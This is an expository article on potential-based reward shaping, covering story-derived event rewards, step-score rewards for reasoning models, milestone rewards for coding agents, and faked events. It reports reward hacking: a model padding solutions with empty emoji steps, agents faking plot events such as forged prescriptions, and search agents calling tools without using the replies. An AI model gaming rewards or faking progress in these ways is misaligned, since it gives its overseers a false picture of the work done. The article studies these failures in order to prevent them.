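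Most methods of choosing actions depend only on the differences between the estimates in a state. Raising all the estimates by the same amount doesn't affect the choice, so the two agents also behave identically. Wiewiora concludes that when an agent can store its estimates in a table, the designer might as well set their starting values instead of adding shaping rewards.

A potential is a first guess about which states are valuable. The agent corrects a wrong guess with enough experience, but it may need a great deal. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that an agent whose starting estimates are too low can take exponentially long to find a goal for the first time. In environments without chance, if the estimates start too high, the time is at most polynomial in the number of states and actions. A potential that makes the right path look poor can therefore delay learning for longer than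 it is practical to train.

The equivalence also has limits with neural networks, which don't store a separate estimate for every state, so updating the estimate for one state changes the estimates for others. Bahrpeyma points to experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding the same constant to every potential made shaping work measurably better with neural networks. In theory, this only shifts every return by a constant and shouldn't matter.

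A designer can improve the first guess at the potential while the agent is learning. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) refines a potential throughout training with help from a model that interprets images and text. The shaping terms still cancel if each step subtracts the old state's potential as it was when the agent arrived there and adds the new state's potential as it is when the agent arrives. Bahrpeyma warns that this can fail when an agent stores experiences and learns from them again later. If the program updates the new state's potential in a stored experience but not the old state's, the terms no longer cancel.

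### Language models that repeat reasoning steps

Experiments with language models learning mathematics show what can happen without this cancellation. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models on a reward for correct final answers plus a reward for each reasoning step. A second model provided the step rewards by estimating whether the solution was correct so far. It had learned to do this from examples that counted a step as correct if at least one of eight attempts to continue from it reached the right answer.

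The trained model soon found a reward loop. In one solution that the researchers reproduce, it wrote five real steps that scored between 0.93 and 0.98, then kept adding "steps" that consisted of a single word or an emoji and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. Every positive score added to the solution's total reward, which came to 146. A correct answer had a weight of 5 in training, so about 42 empty steps at 0.12 each added as much reward as solving the problem.

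The researchers tried two repairs. *Clip* subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

reward for step k = min(score(k) − η, 0).

A good step then earns nothing and a bad one costs something, so extra steps can never add to the total. *Delta* rewards each step with the difference between its own score and the next one's. The step before the last earns its full score, and the last step earns only the reward for a correct answer. For a solution with K steps, the rewards from step k onwards are

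(score(k) − score(k+1)) + (score(k+1) − score(k+2)) + … + score(K−1),

which telescopes to score(k). A whole solution can therefore earn no more than the score of its first step, plus the reward for being right.

The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters that always output its most likely next word.

| Reward in training | Accuracy |
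|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer and step scores | 11.2% |
| With Clip | 30.3% |
| With Delta | 30.7% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

Training with the unrepaired step scores left the model far worse than before. The 11.2 percent comes from the first of five passes through the data, and accuracy declined further after that. Both repairs prevented the collapse, but the benefit of the repaired step scores is less clear. Across six models, training with both repairs changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points compared with rewarding only correct answers. The gains were somewhat larger and more consistent when the models generated text with some randomness.

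Gao and colleagues also took solutions they had padded themselves and used them to test two common ways of discouraging long answers. A repetitive solution could still get a higher total than the original, both with a fixed penalty per step and with an average over the number of steps.

Delta resembles potential-based shaping but subtracts in the opposite order. Under shaping, a step's reward is the potential after it minus the potential before it. The rewards from any point onwards then add up to minus the potential of the solution so far, which the next step can't change. Under Delta, they add up to the score of the next step, which the model has yet to write. Suppose one opening step scores 0.95 and leads to a correct answer 60 percent of the time, while another scores 0.50 and leads to a correct answer 65 percent of the time. With a weight of 5 on correctness, the first has an expected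 total of 0.95 + 3.00 = 3.95 under Delta, and the second 0.50 + 3.25 = 3.75. Delta therefore favors the opening that is more often wrong, while strict shaping would favor the other.

Delta also leaves a small incentive to pad. Once the model has finished a solution, giving the answer earns only the reward for correctness, while writing an empty step first adds 0.12. Delta subtracts the penalty for the empty step from the previous step's reward, so it doesn't reduce the reward for continuing. Gao and colleagues still report stable training with Delta. Adding Clip removes the incentive because an empty step then has a negative score, which may be one reason the combination did best.

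Clip's rewards do not form a telescoping sum. Clip penalizes steps that the scorer rates poorly, so training may favor a short solution over a slightly more reliable one that includes several such steps.

### Software agents that break and repair code

*SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from the work of Ng, Harada and Russell and rewards changes in a potential more directly. Its agents fix bugs in real software projects, which can take a hundred or more actions. In ordinary training, the agent learns only whether the finished code passes all the required tests. Cui and colleagues also measure the agent's progress after each action.

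Their potential for bug fixing has two parts. The first measures how many of the relevant files the agent has found. A file counts as 0.2 once its name has appeared in a search and 1 once the agent has read its contents, and the program never lowers these values. The second is the share of initially failing tests that now pass. If any tests that used to pass now fail, the program subtracts 0.1 plus half the share of previously passing tests that the agent has broken. The overall potential is 0.05 times the first part plus 0.2 times the second, and the agent earns the change in potential after each action.

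Suppose a bug comes with four failing tests and a hundred passing ones. Fixing one of the four raises the potential by 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Breaking one of the hundred lowers it by 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.005) = 0.021, and repairing that test restores the 0.021. An agent that breaks and repairs the same test fifty times therefore gains nothing. Rereading a file also adds no reward.

Running the tests after every change would slow training, so the researchers copy the agent's changes to a second, isolated version of the project and test them there while the agent keeps working. This added about two seconds to the average bug-fixing attempt, which took more than five minutes.

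They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,952 tasks and tested it on two sets of real bugs, SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. The table gives the average success rate over four attempts, with the average number of turns in brackets.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.6% (80) | 30.8% (86) |
| No milestone rewards | 59.4% (116) | 34.7% (116) |
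| Only the file part | 60.7% (96) | 35.8% (96) |
| Only the test part | 62.0% (87) | 38.0% (88) |
| Full SWE-MILE | 63.8% (82) | 39.3% (78) |

Agents with milestone rewards solved more bugs in fewer turns, the opposite of what padding would produce. This is encouraging for rewards based on changes in a potential. It doesn't isolate the benefit of penalizing lost progress, though, because the researchers didn't train an agent that was rewarded for each repaired test but not penalized for breaking one.

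SWE-MILE also departs from the strict formula, and so loses its guarantee. Leaving out γ is harmless in itself, since the reward for the final result isn't discounted either. But the potential doesn't return to zero at the end, so the agent keeps up to 0.25 for its progress. An agent that always reads every relevant file and fixes nine tests in ten, but never solves a bug, earns 0.05 + 0.18 = 0.23 per attempt. That is more than the average of 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.125 earned by an agent that solves one bug in ten completely and makes no progress on the rest.

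SWE-MILE departs from strict shaping in a second way, which is how it assigns credit to actions. Under strict shaping, an action is credited with its own change in potential and all the later ones, so the changes from breaking a test and immediately repairing it add up to zero. In SWE-MILE, an action gets its own change plus a fifth of the later changes, with more distant ones counting for less. Cui and colleagues added this share so that a search that leads to a good edit gets some of the credit. An action that breaks a test still keeps 82 percent of its penalty even when the next action repairs it. This discourages pointless damage, but it also discourages sensible rewrites that have to break tests for a while. The penalties are small compared with the reward for the final result, so such a rewrite may still earn more reward overall.

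The researchers also trained agents to write whole projects from a description, using the number of passing tests as the potential. Each newly passing test adds 0.1 to the reward and each newly failing one subtracts 0.1. To keep single actions from dominating, they count at most 3 newly passing tests and 6 newly failing ones per action. The uneven limits are meant to punish damage more heavily than they reward progress, but they do the reverse for a large break. An action that breaks ten tests loses only 0.6. Repairing them over four actions, as three, three, three and one, earns 1.0, so the agent gains 0.4 overall with the same tests passing as before.

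An agent trained to maximize the total would have a reward loop here. SWE-MILE is protected because the damaging action gets only a small share of the later gains, and its own credit is still about −0.44. Its agents also took fewer turns than those trained on final results alone (90 compared with 124 on one of the two test sets), so they don't seem to have exploited the gap.

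## What potential-based shaping costs when the potential comes from a story

Because of policy invariance, potential-based shaping can't correct a wrong task reward, even when the story is right. Suppose the task reward in the errand is only for bringing the drugs home quickly, with 10 on arrival and −1 for every other step. Theft then returns −3.72 and the honest errand returns −6.66, a difference of 2.94. If we add shaping with a potential of 10 for each plot event the agent has completed, the shaping rewards add up to zero over every complete episode, so theft is still better by 2.94. No other potential would help, even if the customer paid in every story.

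This is a serious drawback, because Harrison and Riedl turned to stories to stop this kind of theft. Their event rewards worked by changing which policy was best.

In Pharmacy World, the event rewards were the only positive rewards. If a designer turned them into shaping rewards and added no task reward, every policy that finished would earn the same total, −Φ(s₀), whether the agent bought the drugs or stole them. Adding a penalty of −1 per step would then favor the fastest way to finish.

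A designer can avoid the problem by also using the story to define the task reward. Suppose arriving home earns 10 only if the agent has completed a path through the trajectory tree, and −1 otherwise. The thief's return drops to −7.18, while the honest errand still returns −6.66. The honest errand is now the better policy, and shaping can speed up learning without changing which policy is better. Parac and Ardon's reward machines combine a completion reward with shaping in this way. But the story then influences conduct only through the completion reward, so the designer needs to know which stories are acceptable from start to finish.

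### Letting the agent keep part of its reward

One-time rewards do influence the agent's behavior. Without discounting, they match shaping with a potential of 10 per recorded event, except that the agent keeps the event points that strict shaping would subtract at the end of the episode.

A designer could also take back only some of the points. The table lists undiscounted returns for the errand, with the same task reward as before and 10 points per event. The honest agent completes six events in 18 steps, and the thief completes three in 12.

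| Share of event points the agent keeps | Honest errand | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| None (strict shaping) | −7 | −1 |
| One fifth | 5 | 5 |
| One quarter | 8 | 6.5 |
| All (one-time rewards) | 53 | 29 |

The agent does better by being honest if it keeps more than a fifth of its points, but a smaller share makes padding less attractive. A second prescription earns 10 points and takes three extra steps, so it's worth getting only if the agent keeps more than three tenths of those points. Any share between a fifth and three tenths prevents both theft and this padding. But if stealing saved ten steps instead of six, the agent would need to keep more than a third to stay honest, and it would then collect the second prescription too. A designer who doesn't know the agent's world in detail can't tell whether any share would prevent both.

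Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, deliberately let agents keep a quarter of their progress points. Their agents are language models that carry out long computing tasks, such as rebuilding a shop's database from six months of messy records. A program creates each task by generating correct data and then corrupting it, so the researchers know what every stage of the repair should look like. The potential Φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the work is correct. Each part of the work gets no more credit than the weakest part it depends on, so a correct summary based on a wrong table earns nothing.

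After each turn, the agent earns a quarter of the change in Φ. It loses points if it damages finished work, and it gains nothing overall by breaking and repairing the same thing. An attempt that passes the final test earns 1 more. Over a whole attempt, this adds up to

1 for passing + 0.25 × final Φ.

Every successful attempt therefore earns 1.25, and no failed one earns more than 0.25.

Hu and colleagues keep the final potential because their model learns from the differences between many attempts at the same task. If every attempt fails and earns zero, the model has nothing to learn from. With a success rate of 5 percent and eight attempts per task, this happens 66 percent of the time. In a check on one kind of database task, all 192 attempts earned zero for the final result, but Φ varied within every group of eight. Resetting the potential to zero at the end would have given all the failed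 attempts the same total.

This changes the objective. Suppose one policy passes 10 percent of the time and completes 90 percent of the work when it fails, for an average reward of 0.33. Another passes 20 percent of the time but completes only 10 percent of the work when it fails, for an average reward of 0.27. The first policy gets a higher reward despite succeeding half as often. Hu and colleagues show that such a reversal is possible only when the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

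After training, a model with 27 billion parameters improved its success rate from 12 to 16 percent per attempt on 18 computing and mathematics tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. The share of tasks it solved at least once in five attempts rose from 17 to 28 percent, matching GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. On subsets of two harder benchmarks, its success rate per attempt rose from 9 to 14 percent for Terminal-Bench 3.0 and from 4 to 10 percent for Terminal-Bench 4.0.

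To compare rewards, the researchers used a smaller model with 9 billion parameters and the same 18 tasks.

| Reward in training | Average score | Solved at least once in five attempts | GPU-hours per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.25 | 6% | – |
| Final result only | 0.25 | 6% | 16.7 |
| Final result and level of Φ at every turn | 0.29 | 6% | 9.7 |
| Final result and change in Φ | 0.29 | 11% | 9.0 |

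Rewarding progress clearly helped, but the evidence for rewarding changes in Φ instead of its level is weak. The average scores are equal, and the difference between 6 and 11 percent is one task out of 18. The agents' behaviour is more informative. Those rewarded for the level of Φ took longer and more often ran out of room before submitting their work, as one would expect when an agent earns points for staying in a good state.

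Hu and colleagues score only the files the agent has produced, so two routes to the same files earn the same reward. This makes sense for a database, but in a story, scoring only the result would reward the agent equally whether it bought or stole the drugs on the kitchen table. A potential meant to discourage theft has to include a record of how the agent got the drugs.

### Why late events can bring a penalty

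With discounting, shaping rewards no longer match one-time rewards, and the difference grows with the length of the plot. Let Φ be 10k after k events, with γ = 0.9. Completing the next event earns

0.9 × 10(k + 1) − 10k = 9 − k.

The first event earns 9 and the second earns 8. The tenth earns nothing, and every event after that brings a penalty.

The best policy is still the same, because waiting is penalized even more. A step without a new event earns 0.9 × 10k − 10k = −k, so completing an event is always 9 points better than waiting. But an agent has to learn this. If its estimates start at zero, completing the fifteenth event for the first time lowers its estimate for the right action below zero. It then prefers actions it hasn't tried, and may need to try them all several times before it returns to the right one.

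The problem starts sooner when an event takes several steps, because the agent pays for waiting on each of them. In the errand, where each event takes three steps, the shaping rewards for a whole event add up to

0.729 × 10(k + 1) − 10k.

This is already negative for the fourth event, entering the pharmacy. If each event took 24 steps, it would be negative from the second event on. Story potentials are especially prone to this because a plot event often covers dozens of primitive actions.

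The end of the errand looks even worse to a learning agent, because the potential drops from 50 to 0 when it gets home, so arriving earns 10 − 50 = −40. *Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Berg and Kudenko, 2023) therefore keeps the potential from exceeding the reward for reaching the goal. In the errand, this would mean a potential of at most 2 per event.

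They also let the potential grow exponentially, multiplying it by a fixed number b each time the agent completes a step of a plan. Completing a step then earns (γb − 1)Φ, which is positive throughout the plan if b is greater than 1/γ. With b = 2 and γ = 0.9, completing a step earns 0.8Φ and waiting loses 0.1Φ, so the reward and the penalty both grow as the agent progresses.

An exponentially growing potential makes early rewards very small. If a plan has twenty steps and b is 2, the potential after the first step is about two millionths of its final value. If events take 24 actions each, b must exceed 12.5 to keep their total shaping reward positive, and the first event then earns almost nothing. Exponential growth suits long plans with short steps better than stories, whose events are often far apart.

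*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, by Müller and Kudenko, proposes another adjustment. Adding the constant b/(γ − 1) to every potential except that of final states raises the reward by b for every step that doesn't end the episode. (This b differs from the one above.) With γ = 0.9, subtracting 60 from every such potential adds 6 to each of these rewards.

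| Events completed so far | Next event | Waiting | Next event after the shift | Waiting after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 15 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | −5 | 10 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | −9 | 6 | −3 |
| 14 | −5 | −14 | 1 | −8 |

The fifteenth event now earns a positive reward, but so does waiting early in the plot. The shift adds the same amount to both, so completing an event is still only 9 points better than waiting. For any whole-number shift, at most nine events in a row can earn a positive reward while waiting earns none. Müller and Kudenko prove a similar limit for potentials that vary continuously, and their experiments use both the shift and exponential growth.

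The shift is good at cancelling a constant reward or penalty in the task itself. In Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, every step carries a penalty of 1. Agents learned the best policies when the shift added 1 per step. Of the other shifts tested, only a shift of zero also led to policies that solved the task reliably.

The shift can also make endings too attractive, because final states must keep a potential of zero. After the shift in the table, ending an episode early earns an extra 60. Müller and Kudenko tested the matching shift in a grid task with a reward of −1 for each step. Some agents reached the goal quickly, but others kept returning to a place where the time limit had once ended an episode. The guarantee still holds in theory, but these agents didn't find the goal within 250,000 training steps.

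### Asking people for a potential

A story contains events but no numbers, and most people would struggle to rate how promising a state is from 0 to 50. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, asked people for subgoals, which are easier to give. Ten people each marked two subgoals on a map of four connected rooms, and two more in a maze through which an agent steers a ball. Another five, asked to "teach behavior like you would teach your child", described in writing how a robot arm should pick up an object and move it.

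The program then set the potential to a constant η times the number of subgoals the agent had reached in order. The potential therefore depends on where the agent has been as well as where it is now. Okudo and Yamada prove that this dependence on the past doesn't affect policy invariance, because the potential before an action is the same whichever action the agent chooses.

They compared these agents with agents that had random subgoals, agents with no shaping, and agents whose potential was η at a subgoal and zero elsewhere.

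| Measure | People's subgoals | Random subgoals | No shaping | Potential only at subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms: episodes until the agent needed under 50 steps | 35.9 | 37.7 | 53.9 | 376 |
| Four rooms: steps to the goal after training | 19.1 | 19.1 | 24.9 | 552 |
| Ball maze: episodes until the agent needed under 1,000 steps | 63.7 | 72.4 | 101 | 92 |
| Robot arm: success rate after training | 73% | 53% | 63% | 51% |

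The potential that was nonzero only at subgoals did badly because the agent lost η as soon as it moved on towards the goal. A potential of 10 inside the pharmacy and 0 outside has the same fault, since it penalizes the agent for leaving with the drugs. Policy invariance guarantees that such potentials don't change the best policy, but after 1,000 episodes in the four rooms, agents trained with the subgoal-only potential needed 552 steps on average for a route that others completed in 19.

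People's subgoals weren't much better than random ones in the two navigation tasks. Okudo and Yamada suggest that many random subgoals happened to lie on a good route, about 65 percent in the four rooms and 20 percent in the maze. No random subgoals did in the robot task, where people's subgoals had a much larger advantage. But with only ten training runs per method, the differences in final success rate on the robot task were not statistically significant.

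The robot task is also the closest to storytelling, because people answered in words. All five people named the same two subgoals, reaching the object and grasping it. This is an encouraging sign for getting subgoals from stories, although a task with two obvious stages is an easy case.

People can also give advice about actions, such as rewarding every move to the right. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that learns a potential from such advice, so that the shaping rewards come to match it. They argued that the best policy would stay the same if the potential started at zero. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found an error in this argument in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*.

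The learned potential depends on the action as well as the state, so shaping subtracts a different amount from each action's value, which can change how the actions rank. Suppose two actions are worth 7 and 5, and their potentials are 0 and −3. Their shaped values are 7 and 8, so the worse action looks better. Behboudian and colleagues gave an agent in a grid of four squares bad advice that rewarded it for moving away from the goal, and it never settled on the best route.

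Adding the current potential back before choosing an action restores the correct order. But in the researchers' test, an agent using the corrected method with good advice learned more slowly than an agent with no advice.

Behboudian and colleagues then tried their own method, which leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns separate estimates for the task and for the advice. It uses both to choose its actions, but the weight on the advice shrinks to zero during training. This sped up learning when the advice was good and still led to the best policy when the advice was bad. The researchers let good advice fade over 50 episodes and bad advice over 5, so a designer may need some idea of the advice's quality beforehand.

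Letting a story's influence fade makes sense if the story is meant to help an agent find the goal, but if it is meant to teach the agent to pay for things, the lesson disappears before training ends.

### Getting a potential from text

A program can also derive numbers from stories directly. Tambwekar, Dhuliawala and colleagues wanted a neural network to write plots that end in a chosen way, such as with a marriage (*Controllable Neural Story Plot Generation via Reward Shaping*, 2018). Their network writes a plot as a series of events, each with a verb and up to three nouns. They scored every verb in a set of summaries of films with soap-opera-like plots by how often it came before the goal verb and how near the two tended to be. In stories about falling in love, for example, "meet" tends to come closer to the goal than "leave".

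These scores resemble potentials because they estimate how close a plot is to its ending. But Tambwekar and colleagues reward the network for each new verb's score, not for the change from the previous score, so policy invariance doesn't apply.

A network trained to reach a marriage could also jump straight to the wedding. To discourage this, the researchers sorted the verbs into groups by score. During training, the network could choose its next verb only from the group one level above its current verb's group, so it had to approach the goal in stages.

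With this restriction, 93.8 percent of the plots reached the goal, compared with 37.7 percent for the original network. They took about five events to reach it, while film plots containing the goal took seven or eight. In a separate test, 175 people rated a small sample of plots that other people had rewritten as readable sentences. They rated plots made with the restriction significantly higher than the original network's for having a plausible order of events and following a single plot.

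When the researchers kept the reward but removed the restriction on which verb could come next, only 19.9 percent of the plots reached the goal, fewer than before the extra training. The restriction was therefore essential. It resembles a trajectory tree more than a potential, because it limits the next event instead of just making some events more rewarding.

These scores would also need conversion before an agent in a grid world could use them. They measure distance in story events, and two neighboring events in a text may be one step or sixty steps apart in the agent's world. A potential based on the unconverted scores could still leave the best policy unchanged, but it might guide learning poorly.

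Language models are another source. *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested plans that the models of the time generated for short tasks. The plans were usually incomplete, consistently failed to reach the goal, and didn't help as a basis for shaping. Models have improved much since, so this result may no longer hold.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* gives a model two pictures of a robot's workspace and a short description of the goal, and has it choose the picture closer to the goal. This is a simpler task than producing a plan. A second network learns a potential from many such choices. In seven robot tasks, the choices were right between 48 and 75 percent of the time, while always choosing the same side would have been right 49.5 percent of the time.

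Even so, shaping sped up learning in all five tasks where the choices were better than chance. A method that used similar choices directly as a reward interfered with learning in three of the five. In another task, the researchers replaced the model with a program whose accuracy they could control, and the agent eventually learned even when every choice was wrong.

Policy invariance means that a bad potential can slow an agent down but can't give it a new goal. A designer with sixty stories from anonymous strangers might want that protection, but it also means that the lessons the designer hoped to teach with those stories can't change the agent's goal.

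### What shaping gains in practice

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of the benefits of potential-based shaping outside small grids. The study trained a simulated humanoid robot to run at a requested speed and direction. The basic reward covered speed, turning, smooth movement and staying within mechanical limits. Agents could also earn rewards for an upright body, a height of 0.60 metres and a symmetrical leg position. One group earned these extra rewards directly at every step, and another earned them only for changes in these features, as in potential-based shaping.

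The potential-based version learned only slightly faster than the others and earned slightly more of the basic reward. Its results were more consistent, with about half the variance of the direct version across ten training runs. It was also much easier to tune. The potential-based agents performed about as well when the weight of each extra reward was changed from a tenth of its usual value to ten times that value. Agents with large direct rewards sacrificed running to improve their posture.

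Shaping may not always be so easy to tune. Okudo and Yamada found that performance depended strongly on η, and the best value was about a hundredth of the reward for reaching the goal. Shaping may have been easier to tune for the running robot because the robot had a useful basic reward at every step, while Okudo and Yamada's navigating agents had only their reward for reaching the goal.

The robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres with the direct reward, almost exactly as requested, and at 0.639 metres with the potential-based reward. The direct reward would be the better choice for a designer who cared about height for its own sake.

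But shaping did change the robot's gait. Agents trained with only the basic reward ran with their legs turned inward, probably because this kept them from falling early in training. The habit later made fast turns harder. Both kinds of extra reward corrected it. In theory, the potential-based reward doesn't change which gait is best, but it can help an agent abandon a poor gait it would otherwise have kept.

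Jeon and colleagues also departed from the strict formula. They found that discounting the potential made learning unstable, so they used the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), although the agents discounted their rewards with γ = 0.99. The plain difference can be rewritten as

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The part in square brackets is strict shaping. The rest is a direct reward of 0.01 × Φ(s′) at every step, so the agents still had a slight incentive to adopt the requested posture. This incentive may have contributed to the change in gait, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the shaping.

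A potential from a story could correct an agent in the same way if the agent had a habit that also reduced its task reward, such as wandering around town before going to the doctor. But stealing the drugs earns more task reward than buying them, so an agent that learns well enough will still steal.

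## Faked events and mistaken matches

One-time rewards, trajectory trees and potential-based shaping determine what an event earns once the event detector has registered it. None of them checks whether the event really happened, so all three depend on the detector being right.

The detector may mistakenly match a plot event to an unrelated action, even while the agent is still acting at random. The agent may then learn to fake the event with that action because it takes less effort than the real event. An agent may also fake an event by producing a sign of it without the event taking place. For example, if the detector looks for a sheet of paper headed "Prescription", the agent can write one itself.

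Wang, Tian and colleagues explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) why detector mistakes rarely stay harmless. An evaluator that reduces behaviour to a single score gives many different behaviours the same score, and training pushes the agent towards the easiest of them.

### The bank robbery study

Harrison and Riedl's simulated bank robbery shows how a matching error can cause strange behaviour. A single learning program chooses actions, one at a time, for John the robber, Sally the teller and the police. Its 97 possible actions include moving in or out of the bank, handing over an object, showing a gun, opening the cash register and pressing the alarm. The scenario ends when John leaves with the money, dies or goes into custody.

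To match these actions to the events in the 350,000 or so robbery plots, the researchers used word2vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, so that related words have similar vectors. The vector for a sentence or an action label is the sum of its word vectors. The similarity between an event E and an action label A is

sim(E, A) = (cos(e₁, A) + cos(e₂, A) + … + cos(eₙ, A)) / n,

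where e₁ to eₙ are the vectors of the n sentences that describe the event. The cosine, cos, is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. An action matches an event if the similarity is above a chosen threshold, and events with no matching action drop out of the plots.

Adding up the vectors discards word order. "Sally gives John the money" and "John gives Sally the money" contain the same words, so they have the same vector, though only one fits a robbery story.

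Harrison and Riedl trained the program for 500,000 episodes at each of three thresholds, and also with matches they had chosen by hand.

| Threshold | Plots left | Nodes in the tree | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | A robbery without the police |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Much like the robbery learned from hand-chosen matches |
| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | John shows Sally the gun, which counts as many different events |

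At 0.8, the program matched none of the police's actions to the events that mention the police. At 0.7, it missed Sally taking the money from the register and the police arriving. The characters still learned to do both, presumably because later events depended on them.

With a similarity threshold of 0.6, the program accepted matches that made no sense. For instance, none of the 97 actions really corresponds to "John sees Sally", but the program accepted any action above the threshold. Showing the gun was a quick way to earn these rewards. A match earned 2 multiplied by its similarity, so any match above 0.6 earned more than 1.2. If the proper action for an event has a similarity of 0.8 but needs one ordinary step first, it is worth −1 + 0.9 × 1.6 = 0.44, much less than the 1.2 or more earned by showing the gun at once.

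The trajectory tree doesn't prevent this. Each match moves the agent to a new node, where the same action may match the next event too. John can therefore keep earning rewards by showing the gun until he reaches an event that the action doesn't match. The tree limits this repetition to the length of the plot, but false matches still allow some of the behaviour it was meant to stop.

Harrison and Riedl call a policy consistent if its best sequence of actions corresponds to a plot used in training. All the story-trained policies were consistent, including the one at 0.6, although the researchers add that most people would probably find its behaviour unnatural.

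The measure can't detect false matches because it relies on the same matches as the reward. Once the program matches showing the gun to "John sees Sally", any run in which John shows the gun counts as containing that event. The measure can't detect missing events either, since the program removes them from the plots before the comparison. At 0.8, a robbery without the police was consistent because the police no longer appeared in any plot. Consistency therefore shows that the agent learned to earn its rewards, but checking whether it acted out the stories would require comparing its actions with the original sentences.

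### Missing events or accepting false ones

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more real events to be missed. A missed event does little harm if later events require it anyway, as with Sally and the cash register, but more if the agent can proceed without it, as with buying the drugs in Pharmacy World.

False matches reward the agent for actions that no storyteller described, and training then makes those actions more likely. They can be common even when the detector is fairly accurate, because agents take far more primitive actions than there are plot events. Suppose a detector wrongly accepts 2 percent of the actions that don't match. If its errors are independent, an agent that takes 50 such actions before the next event has a 64 percent chance of at least one false match.

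*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) uses a more recent version of the same matching method to train agents that operate a phone. A language model extracts milestones from the agent's successful attempts, and a network that converts whole sentences into vectors compares these milestones with descriptions of the agent's actions. The researchers labelled 500 pairs by hand, about half of them real matches. The network's accuracy on these pairs peaked at 81.3 percent with a threshold of 0.75. The language model GPT-4o reached 85.4 percent but took about 780 seconds, compared with 11 for the network.

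Even with this imperfect detector, the larger of two agents completed 44.0 percent of tasks on a phone benchmark when rewarded for milestones, compared with 39.7 percent when rewarded only for the outcome. It probably helped that the program compares each action only with the next milestone, which leaves fewer chances for a false match, and that the milestones come from the agent's own attempts, so their wording suits its actions. Stories by people who have never seen the agent's world lack that second advantage. The method compares only descriptions, so "tap Save" can match a milestone about saving a file even if the phone did not save it.

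### What a fake earns under each remedy

Suppose the agent in the errand can forge a prescription in one step, just after leaving home, and the pharmacist doesn't check it. The table compares forging a prescription, getting a real one, and going without, using a discount factor of 0.9. The last column is the difference between forging and going without.

| Reward | Real prescription | No prescription | Forged prescription | Gain from forging |
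|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time event rewards | 19.4 | 18.2 | 24.3 | 6.1 |
| Trajectory tree | 19.4 | 7.5 | 24.3 | 16.8 |
| Strict shaping, task reward for bringing the drugs home | −6.7 | −5.4 | −5.9 | −0.5 |
| Strict shaping, task reward for completing the story | −6.7 | −7.9 | −5.9 | 2.1 |

With one-time rewards, an agent that forges the prescription earns the full 10 for getting one, but only once. Forging takes two fewer steps than visiting the doctor, so every later reward also comes sooner.

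The tree makes the forgery much more valuable. An agent with no prescription can't earn anything after withdrawing the money, because the tree can't advance until it registers the prescription. The forgery advances the plot, so the agent can again earn rewards for entering the pharmacy, buying the drugs and going home. The more strictly the tree enforces the order of events, the more an agent can gain by faking an event it would otherwise have to complete.

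Strict shaping cancels the reward for the forgery by the end of the episode. If the task reward is only for bringing the drugs home, forging just wastes a step. The agent still does better without a prescription than with a real one, but the task reward causes that, not the shaping. If the agent earns the task reward only by completing a path through the tree, that reward also depends on the detector, and forging increases the agent's total reward again. Policy invariance keeps a bad potential from changing which policies are optimal under the task reward, but it doesn't correct a task reward that accepts fakes.

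Even when the shaping rewards eventually cancel, a faked event can mislead the agent during training. With a potential of 10 per event, the fake raises the potential from 10 to 20 and immediately earns 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8. The agent loses this gain gradually over the following steps and at the end of the episode, and may need many attempts to connect those losses with the fake. Wiewiora's result implies that this is like starting with an estimate for the faked state that is 10 too high.

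A mistaken match can also remove the reward for the real event. If the detector registers a prescription that the agent doesn't have, the agent receives the one-time reward and the tree advances past that event, so a later visit to the doctor earns nothing.

### Going through the motions

Agents built on language models fake steps in similar ways. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that answer questions by searching the web and other sources. These agents are usually rewarded for formatting their search requests correctly and getting the right answer, but not for using what they find. The researchers call the resulting failure *tool-call hacking*, in which an agent requests information but its reasoning doesn't depend on the reply.

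After an existing agent, DeepResearcher, was retrained with a larger set of tools, it made 94.6 percent of its requests to web search and only 3.2 percent to the tool that opens and reads pages. This pattern is suspicious but doesn't prove that the agent ignored its sources, since search results may sometimes be enough.

In a more direct test, the researchers replaced the text of a reply with the single word "content". DeepResearcher often carried on as if it had found the information, while the researchers' own agent recognized that the reply was useless and tried another tool. The researchers give one shortened example and call the contrast consistent, but don't report how often it occurred.

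To prevent the problem, Ma and colleagues give each piece of evidence an identifier. After every reply, the agent must state whether the reply was helpful and cite the pieces it used. Valid citations earn a reward, but an agent could cite evidence it hasn't used. The program also replaces some cited evidence with unrelated text and rewards the agent if it becomes less confident that the reply was helpful. When the agent has called a reply unhelpful, the program inserts a plausible passage and rewards the agent for becoming more confident.

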